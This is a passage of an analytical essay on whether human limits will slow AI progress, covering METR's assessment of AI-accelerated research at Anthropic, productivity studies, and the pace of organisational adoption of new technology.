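The acceleration began when Claude led little of the work. Its AL4 share was still below 1% in February, four months after the date from which METR counts the faster pace, so the early gains must have come from people using Claude as an assistant or from something other than AI. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown since then. But even in October, Anthropic's researchers told METR that the work advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating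 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic seems to have nearly doubled the pace of its research while people still ran it. Their brains hadn't changed, but each of them could get more done. This matters for premise 3 of the objection, which is that people have a nearly fixed capacity to conceive and understand changes.

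The measured acceleration may be too high or too low. AECI covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The old pace may also have been unusually slow. If it was a fifth below normal, the true acceleration would be a factor of about 1.5. Infobae reports that METR warned its own estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

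Outsiders cannot properly check the explanation, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but thinks a public account of what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to achieve it. METR says much of the removed evidence can plausibly be interpreted in more than one way, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR takes no payment from AI companies for this work, though they give it access and free use of their models.

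METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it might have had a reason to overstate its progress instead. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

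### From a doubled pace to tenfold researchers

To improve its models twice as fast, a company may need researchers who work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers roughly tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. Each of the three steps in her argument depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

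Cotra splits progress into hardware and algorithms. A model's capability depends on its effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two parts add up. How much each part contributes is an assumption. If each used to contribute half of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall growth rate to double, because half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the required speed-up in algorithms at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

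Next she works out how much labour those faster algorithms require. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so she uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ L^a × E^(1−a)

L is research labour, E is the computing power for experiments, and a is the weight of labour. Cotra treats labour and computing power as about equally important, so a is one half. If E follows its previous trend, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making that progress two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour.

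The answer is very sensitive to the weight of labour:

| Weight of labour (a) | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2× as fast | Labour needed for 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10× | 39× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 9× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× |

The Cobb–Douglas formula also assumes that labour can make up for a shortage of experiments fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. At an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress, which is less than the first step normally requires. If Cotra's first step is right, either labour can replace experiments more easily than that, or Anthropic's experiments have become cheaper or more plentiful. METR's confident statement is about training compute, so it doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments.

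The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A laboratory that moves faster uses up the easy improvements sooner, so it needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. Suppose algorithms have been improving at 2.5 times the old rate for three months. The laboratory has made 7.5 months' worth of progress at the old rate, so it is 4.5 months ahead. If the old rate was threefold a year, its algorithms are now about 1.5 times as good as they would have been. If the next improvement takes 1.5 times as much research, it needs 2.3 times as much labour under the square-root rule. The requirement rises from about 6 times the old labour to about 14.

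Cotra estimates a speed-up of roughly ten times, though she says that substantially more or less is plausible. She means that it is as if each researcher could think, read and talk ten times as fast, and lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. This is a bigger gain than turning each researcher into a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

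Cotra's estimate is hard to reconcile with machines doing some tasks while people do the rest at their usual speed. Suppose Claude did the 26% of work it leads instantly, and the research couldn't be finished until every part was. For the whole to go ten times as fast, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast as before. That is possible, since AI helps with most of this work too. If Cotra is right, either AI speeds up research much more by assisting people than by taking over their tasks, or good substitutes exist for much of the slow work.

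### What researchers believe about their own speed

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds the result surprisingly close to her own figure.

METR called the polls very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a large gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The polls' match with Cotra's reasoning also means less than it seems to, because that reasoning can give anything from less than three to nearly forty with reasonable weights for labour. Many poll results would have matched some version of it.

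People can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI actually made the tasks take 19% longer, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings.

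The trial used tools from early 2025, far weaker than those of late 2026, so it doesn't show how useful AI is now. It is still a good reason to distrust the polls. The programmers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were working about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. The same proportional error would only reduce a twelvefold gain to an eightfold one. Anthropic's staff may be making a much larger error, but nobody has run a similar trial with the internal models.

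Other surveys gave lower figures. In May 2026, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent to a survey on AI use thought it had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value. For example, a researcher who produces three times as many charts may not have three times as many worth looking at. Looking back to March 2025, the same people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3, although the trial measured a loss in that period.

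METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk. Its objection most relevant to human limits was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before full automation.

People may also mean different things by "productive". The AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggests a stricter definition in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By this definition, AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have each employee do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had achieved this. Cotra's tenfold estimate is for the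 same kind of speed-up, so if she is roughly right, Anthropic has since gone well beyond a level that Redwood said would radically shorten its forecasts.

The amount of code is a more objective measure, though a crude one. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. From this, Kwa (2026) estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output under each of several standard models. For example, in a Cobb–Douglas formula that gives code a weight of one third and everything else two thirds, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two.

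Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. His estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise in lines is only a fourfold rise in work done, and the gain in the example falls from 2 to 1.6. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example of how line counts can mislead, because a later version of the same proof needed fewer than 1% as many lines.

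### The work between tasks

A company can delegate thousands of tasks to AI without automating the research they belong to. People still decide which task comes next, notice when two results contradict each other, and abandon projects that aren't working. Success rates on separate tasks don't measure this work, and neither do most benchmarks, because a test has to start with a problem someone has already chosen.

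A project might have 20 tasks that would each take a person five hours, with half an hour needed after each one for a person to study the result and set up the next. By Amdahl's law, the project would take at least ten hours of human time, however fast the AI agents are.

Agents that can handle longer tasks can reduce the work between tasks as well as the work within them. If the same project needs only two tasks of 50 hours each, there are two handovers instead of 20, and the human time could fall to one hour. The saving is smaller if a person needs much longer to understand 50 hours of an agent's work than five hours of it, or if more of the long tasks fail.

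OpenAI's agents still fail often, succeeding 46% of the time on the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. At that rate, they need about 2.2 attempts on average to get one success, if the attempts are independent. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is slow when a researcher has to read the answer because a program can't easily check it. In an early example, METR (2025) ran an agent on some of the real software tasks from its trial and found that the code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review.

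People probably hold research back most at handovers between tasks at present. This could change, because choosing the next experiment is also a task, and AI companies have good reason to train models to do it. Anthropic's AL4 category already includes work in which Claude gets from a general instruction to a nearly complete result, presumably choosing many of the intermediate steps itself. But no public measurement separates the time researchers spend on tasks from the time they spend between them, so it is hard to tell whether the human share is shrinking towards zero or towards a level above zero.

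### The sceptics' case after November

Six weeks before METR's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam published the most detailed sceptical argument about AI self-improvement, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. According to a summary on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, Naam argues that OpenAI's data suggests AI can automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the last, and that progress had shown no sign of accelerating.

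METR's later report contradicts the last of these claims, at least for Anthropic and for the kind of tasks that benchmarks measure. Naam could not have seen the internal models where the acceleration is clearest. People who took an intelligence explosion more seriously than he did also underestimated the pace. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

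The report less clearly refutes Naam's main estimate. Let k be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement in AI produces by speeding up research. The feedback sustains itself when k reaches 1, so Naam's estimate amounts to a k of 0.1 to 0.2. If k is constant, progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − k) times the pace it would have had without the feedback.

| | Speed-up due to AI | k |
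|---|---|---|
| Naam's estimate | 1.1 to 1.25 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| METR, low end (1.3 overall) | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| METR, index figure (1.9 overall) | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| METR, high end (3 overall) | 2.6 | 0.62 |

The METR rows assume that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. At the central figure, feedback appears to be two to four times as strong as Naam thought. The low end is still compatible with his range, and even the high end is below 1. This comparison is rough because one year is too short to show whether the new pace has settled, and because k should rise as AI takes over more of the research.

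METR's report also does little to weaken Naam's evidence about real research tasks. AECI measures well-specified tasks, and Naam's complaint is that models do far worse on messy ones. Anthropic could have doubled its pace on well-specified tasks without making nearly as much progress on messy ones. METR did see evidence beyond benchmarks that pointed to acceleration, but most of it is in the material that Anthropic removed.

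The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated. According to Noahpinion, they also find that each further unit of progress has cost more in research spending, and their economic model suggests that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Both findings are compatible with a faster pace, and Cotra's argument depends on the second, which is the reason her estimate rises to ten. Whether the acceleration lasts depends on r, that is, whether AI adds research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

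The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to win that race. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models have used persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields to find many results that people had missed. In both fields, a system can check answers and practise on them thousands of times. He also expects working hours to stop being a limit once AI matches the best human researchers. Today's systems work about ten times as fast as people and don't need nights or weekends off, so he calculates that each automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human one.

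His comparison fits some parts of AI research better than others. Making a training program run faster is a lot like a maths problem, because researchers can check the result by timing the program. Whether a new training method will still help in a model a hundred times as large is harder to determine, and a trial at that scale is expensive. Fifty times as much work per researcher would not mean 50 times as much progress if the researchers then spent most of the week waiting for experiments.

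METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic removed the supporting analysis. Cotra warns that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. That extrapolation assumes the speed-up keeps growing, and the same kind of assumption made von Foerster's population curve reach infinity.

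Even a speed-up that doesn't compound would matter for the 2030s. If AI doubled the pace of progress once and never increased it again, progress that forecasters had expected in 2046 at the old rate would arrive in 2036. The human share of research could prevent this only if it started slowing progress at Anthropic more than it did in 2026.

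## How fast organisations and the public take up new technology

A hospital gains nothing from Anthropic's research until its staff use the results, however fast the research goes. Many people who say that humans can only change so fast are thinking of users such as hospital staff, not researchers. The American writer Alvin Toffler made their argument famous in *Future Shock* (1970), where he argued that too much change in too short a time leaves people ill, confused and bad at making decisions.

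Toffler concluded that people have a biological limit on how much they can adapt. Part of his evidence was a study of about 3,000 US Navy men. Researchers gave each man points for recent changes in his life, such as a marriage or a new debt, and then counted illnesses during a cruise. The tenth of the men with the most change had one and a half to two times as much illness as the tenth with the least.

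The study is weak evidence about technology, because getting married is very different from getting a new computer, and men with disrupted lives may have had other reasons to fall ill. Toffler's own figures on household appliances also suggest that uptake can speed up a great deal without any change in human biology. Appliances that reached American shops before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, took an average of 34 years to reach peak production. Those that arrived between 1939 and 1959, such as television, took an average of eight years.

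### Why electric factories took forty years

Organisations can be slower to take up new technology than the people in them. The standard example is the electrification of factories. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity took so long to make factories more productive. Thomas Edison opened his first generating stations in 1882, but according to IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, dynamos had no visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years.

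In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft below the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Owners put the machines that needed the most power closest to the engine and built factories with several storeys to keep the shafts short. Most of the first owners to switch to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but little else.

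The bigger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this required a new building, and few owners wanted to abandon an old one that still worked. Managers and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories. David credited electric motors with about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity during the 1920s.

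Much of the delay therefore had nothing to do with how fast people think. An owner could understand electricity perfectly and still be right to wait ten years. Generators and motors kept improving despite slow adoption.

Electrification may get too much attention, though. The economist Paul Krugman wants to give as much weight as electrification gets to the boom after the Second World War, when productivity rose quickly without radical new technologies, and to the information technology boom, when productivity growth faded disappointingly early. Productivity and technology can evidently diverge for decades, so weak productivity growth is poor evidence that a capability curve is flattening.

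### A limit at every stage

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they regard as transformative. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades because inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it happen on different timescales.

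In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan divides the last step in two, which makes four stages:

| Stage | Example | Evidence of progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with users | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
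| Adaptation | Highly personalised services | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Rapid improvement in a technology does not make organisations adopt it faster. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious, and inventing a better radar would not speed up its replacement.

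Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claim that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. In September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they said it was strange that people had come round to their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone doubt it. METR's time horizons measure capabilities, so they can't settle whether the claim is right. That requires evidence of what people do with AI.

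A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

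Those figures are old for AI, and some have certainly changed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans said they used generative AI in May 2026. Narayanan's slides give an earlier estimate of 40%, with AI assisting only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The share of working hours could still be low, because a count of users doesn't measure how much they use AI.

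Businesses have moved more slowly than individuals. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey, 18% of American firms were using AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, because large firms were more likely to use it. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions.

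*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) describes a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months in the share of American firms using AI. Firms had expected the share to reach 22% within six months. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will use AI in about 2031. If the rise is instead the early part of an S-curve that ends at 100%, they will get there about a year sooner. In the time it takes to reach half, a capability that doubles every four months would double between ten and fourteen times.

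Firms can also use AI without profiting from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This resembles David's account of factories that replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the old drive shafts, although a year is too short to tell whether these companies are doing something similar.

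### A company that told its engineers to double their output

Surveys depend on what managers know and are willing to report, but software companies keep much better records. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of one mid-sized company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to count the pull requests of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a set of changes to a program that a developer submits for review before they become part of it.

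Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. But output was also rising across the company for other reasons. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the true effect could be quite different, and some of the study's alternative methods give much smaller gains.

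The announcement itself made little difference. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and it took around nine months of use to double. Some of this delay was probably time spent learning the tools. But Anthropic also released better models during those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes.

Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the gain was about 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This resembles the pattern in old factories, though age may not be the whole reason, because the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages.

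The extra code then needed review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. It coped largely by skipping human review more often. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, they were still commenting on roughly 1.7 times as many, but this was only slightly more per reviewer. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled.

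This is good evidence for premise 3 of the objection, that human capacity is nearly fixed, at least for careful review. But premise 2 failed at the same company, because people didn't need to review every change. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise, so the code doesn't seem to have suddenly got worse. That measure could easily miss slower damage, such as a program that nobody at the company understands three years later.

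The company gave its developers unlimited AI use and had a lot of new code, so He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound. At most companies the gains have probably been smaller and slower to arrive.

### From code to software that people use

Developers can open more pull requests without customers getting more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub across three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-users might have been using AI privately.

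Developers who adopted all three kinds of tool changed their output as follows:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180%, but releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between writing code and releasing it. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and later human effort at 0.25, which means a lot of extra code can replace only a little review.

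Tadepalli assumed 0.61 for AI research. At 0.25, his ceiling for 90% automation falls from 370-fold to about 22-fold. The 0.25 figure comes from releasing software to the public, which is not AI research, and a laboratory can use an internal program that it would never sell. But the work resembles AI research, and the measurement supports the sceptic's view.

The count of releases may understate AI's effect, because a release can contain more new features than it used to and code takes time to reach users. But the effect is even smaller when measured by how much people use new software. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them in their first three months. A growing share of the new apps had hardly any users. The apps may have been bad, or people may not have had time to find and try them.

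Another large study, *Who is using AI to code?* by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, found an even smaller effect on output. It used a classifier trained to recognise AI-written Python functions in the work of 160,000 developers, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions in the United States but raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%. The paper was published in January 2026, too early to capture that year's agents.

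### Faster than the factory owners

People adopted ChatGPT faster than almost anything before it. It reached 100 million users in about two months, and Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most technologies in history.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a popular chart comparing ChatGPT's early growth with that of other services is unfair. The chart includes social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends join, and Spotify, which at first admitted only people with an invitation. They also say that user numbers in the first two months mostly reflect curiosity. A year later, by their account, ChatGPT had grown to only 200 million users.

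That second point now looks weaker, since ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and curiosity alone wouldn't have kept people using it for years. Its growth shows that individuals will take up a useful product quickly when it costs little and runs on a device they already own. It doesn't show that businesses can reorganise their work as quickly, and the Census figures suggest that most haven't started.

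AI users also avoid some of the work that electricity required. A factory owner who wanted better motors had to buy and install them, but when OpenAI replaces the model behind ChatGPT, users don't have to do anything and may notice only that the answers have improved.

Users don't have to adapt to each improvement separately. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI can start with the latest model without having used any earlier ones, just as many people in Africa got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. This weakens the argument that adaptation must become harder with every doubling. People have to adapt to the difference between their old way of working and the new one, and an AI system that understands ordinary instructions could make that difference smaller even as its capabilities grow. But a far more capable system might also make the difference larger, by making it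 sensible to reorganise the whole hospital.

Slow organisations can also lose customers to new organisations. A company that starts out with AI has no old workflows to replace, much as a new factory had no shafts to replace. Customers can move to such companies without anybody changing their habits, but the shift still takes time. If these companies have 1% of a market and their sales relative to the older companies' grow by 50% a year, they need more than eleven years to reach half the market. If the ratio doubles every year, they need between six and seven years. Competition also does little where new entrants can't easily get in, as in air traffic control, where nobody can set up a rival system.

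### When a technology becomes worth using

Noah Smith gives a different reason to expect sudden change. He argues in Noahpinion that a technology usually has little effect until it is good enough to be worth adopting, and that its contribution to productivity then comes quickly and soon ends. He cites research by Fiszbein and colleagues on electrification and by Bartel on computerised machines. If he is right, a smooth rise in AI capabilities could cause a series of abrupt local changes rather than a smooth rise in GDP.

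This is compatible with David's forty years if factories passed the threshold at different times. One factory might change completely in two years, while the whole industry takes decades because old buildings wear out at different times. The same could be true of AI. If law firms find it worth adopting in 2027, hospitals in 2031 and builders in 2038, each may change quickly, but the national figures will rise gradually.

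The effect of exponential progress on the economy also depends on how these thresholds are spread. If each doubling of AI capability makes the same number of additional tasks worth automating, the number of automated tasks grows linearly while capability grows exponentially. If many tasks have nearly the same threshold, most of them could be automated within a year or two, after a long period in which little seemed to happen.

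Nobody knows how the thresholds are spread, so slow adoption so far is a poor guide to the 2030s. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't show that it will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

Human limits still apply in Smith's account. A hospital can pass the threshold and still need several years to retrain its staff, and its regulator might need longer. But the account implies that an organisation may have been slow in the past because it sensibly judged that the technology wasn't yet worth the trouble, rather than because it couldn't change.

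### Whether AI has to learn from its users

So far, slow adoption has only delayed AI's effects. It could also slow the growth of capabilities, because laboratories plausibly need experience and money from their users.

Narayanan argues in his slides that AI companies have already trained their models on most of what is available on the internet, so the models now have to learn from experience. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades because engineers had to run cars on real roads, find out what went wrong and improve them before they could safely deploy more.

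In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion between Cotra and Narayanan, Cotra describes two limits on how fast AI is adopted. Developers have to wait for data, and people may not want a system tested on them while it still makes mistakes.

The limit applies to driving, and probably to robots and much of medicine. It hardly applies to mathematics, where Claude could practise on problems with checkable answers, or to most of the software tasks behind METR's curve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes this as the main difference between Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and the scenario *AI 2027*. In the essay, every advance depends on feedback from people using the last one, while in *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, with AI research that needs little from the outside world.

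The scenario fits the events of 2026 better in AI research itself. Anthropic could use its own model, Claude, to speed up its research long before most American firms had adopted AI at all. An AI laboratory can learn about research tasks from its own staff, but it can't learn to run a hospital that way. If Narayanan is right, AI could keep improving rapidly at the tasks done inside AI laboratories and much more slowly at the tasks that make up most of the economy.

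### How sales pay for the next model

Laboratories pay for computing partly with money from sales and partly with money from investors, who expect larger sales later. If customers stopped buying, the laboratories would eventually have to stop expanding, and capabilities would improve more slowly.

Revenue also measures adoption better than a count of users does. It reflects both how many people use AI and how intensively they use it, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*.

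OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion for 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. In late September 2026, Axios reported that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). A source told Reuters that Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

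Neither of the 2026 figures is very reliable. Axios relied on unnamed sources and Reuters on a single one. In mid-August, a press report had put OpenAI at just over $40 billion, so either its sales grew by around 70% in seven weeks or the reports used different measures. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which exaggerates the yearly total if that month was unusually good. Revenue also has to cover other costs, so not all of it can go towards new computers.

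Revenue is clearly growing, though the amounts are much less certain. OpenAI's revenue would have grown 2.5-fold in nine months even if the true figure for September was only $50 billion. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, training spending has to rise 2.1- to 2.8-fold a year for training compute to grow three- to fourfold a year. So up to late 2026, slow adoption was not limiting the money available for larger models.

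The share of American firms using AI rose by only four percentage points, so the growth in laboratories' revenue probably came largely from existing customers spending far more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

Spending on AI can't keep outpacing developers' output for long. Spending per developer rose about twentyfold while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Another twentyfold rise would bring the bill to about $17,000 a month per developer, which is more than many engineers cost. A company would pay that only if AI replaced engineers or made their work far more valuable. If AI produces 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, and nobody uses the additional apps, customers will eventually refuse to pay more. The gap between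 writing code and releasing it could then begin to affect AI capabilities.

If OpenAI's revenue really was $70 billion and grew 2.1-fold every year, it would pass $10 trillion in 2033, or in 2031 if it grew 2.8-fold a year. That is nearly a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. AI could earn that much only by doing a large share of the world's work, so hospitals, builders and governments would have to adopt it, as well as programmers. Investors can make up for missing revenue for a while, but only if they believe the customers will come.

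Slow adoption could therefore limit capabilities in the early 2030s, even though it didn't in 2026. It would slow growth less than one might expect. If growth in revenue and in spending on computing both fell to 30% a year, training compute would still grow about 1.8-fold a year, instead of three- to fourfold, because each dollar would buy more computing each year.

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would double about every five months, compared with every three and a half months at the old rate. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, though, because a laboratory with weaker sales would have less computing power for experiments.

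## Limits set by experiments, construction, power and money

An AI company has to turn money from customers or investors into chips, buildings and electricity before that money can improve a model, and these take time to produce however fast people or machines think. The objection from human limits assumes that people are the binding constraint, the limit that sets the pace. If experiments or power stations set the pace instead, growth could still slow, and replacing people with machines would do little to prevent it.

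### Kelly's argument against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the writer who had criticised Kurzweil's reasoning about trends, made this argument in *Thinkism* (2008), on his blog The Technium. He imagined an AI smarter than any human appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and argued that "not much" would happen the next day. Enthusiasts expected such an AI to work out protein folding within hours, order custom proteins from laboratories by email and have working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly used the word thinkism for the belief behind these expectations, that enough intelligence can solve problems by itself.

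He replied that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading everything published, because the answer depends on experiments that nobody has done. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Simulations can help, but somebody has to test them against the real process, and the test takes as long as the process does.

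Protein folding has since given both sides some support. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. AI can evidently get much more out of old experimental results than people have. But AlphaFold was trained on structures that people had spent decades measuring, and it doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does.

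Kelly thought smarter-than-human AI might well arrive before 2045. His argument is mostly about what such AI could then do, so he could be right about cancer and ageing even if AI capabilities kept growing exponentially. Slow experiments would limit that growth only if AI research also had to wait for them.

### How much of a drug trial is biology

Drug trials are a good example of Kelly's point, but much of the time they take has nothing to do with biology. In an imaginary trial, recruiting the patients takes 18 months, observing the last of them takes 12, and analysis and approval take another 12. Only the 12 months of observation, out of 42 in total, are spent waiting for biology. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, the trial would take 15 months. Getting below 12 would require a quicker way to tell whether the drug worked.

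A better drug would also shorten recruitment. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Recruiting them would take two months instead of 18. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study.

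Amodei gives the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months, as an example of faster trials. Some of that time was institutional delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the US regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Amodei thinks approval should arguably have taken about two months. That seems very optimistic, since people received two doses three or four weeks apart and researchers then had to wait to see who became infected.

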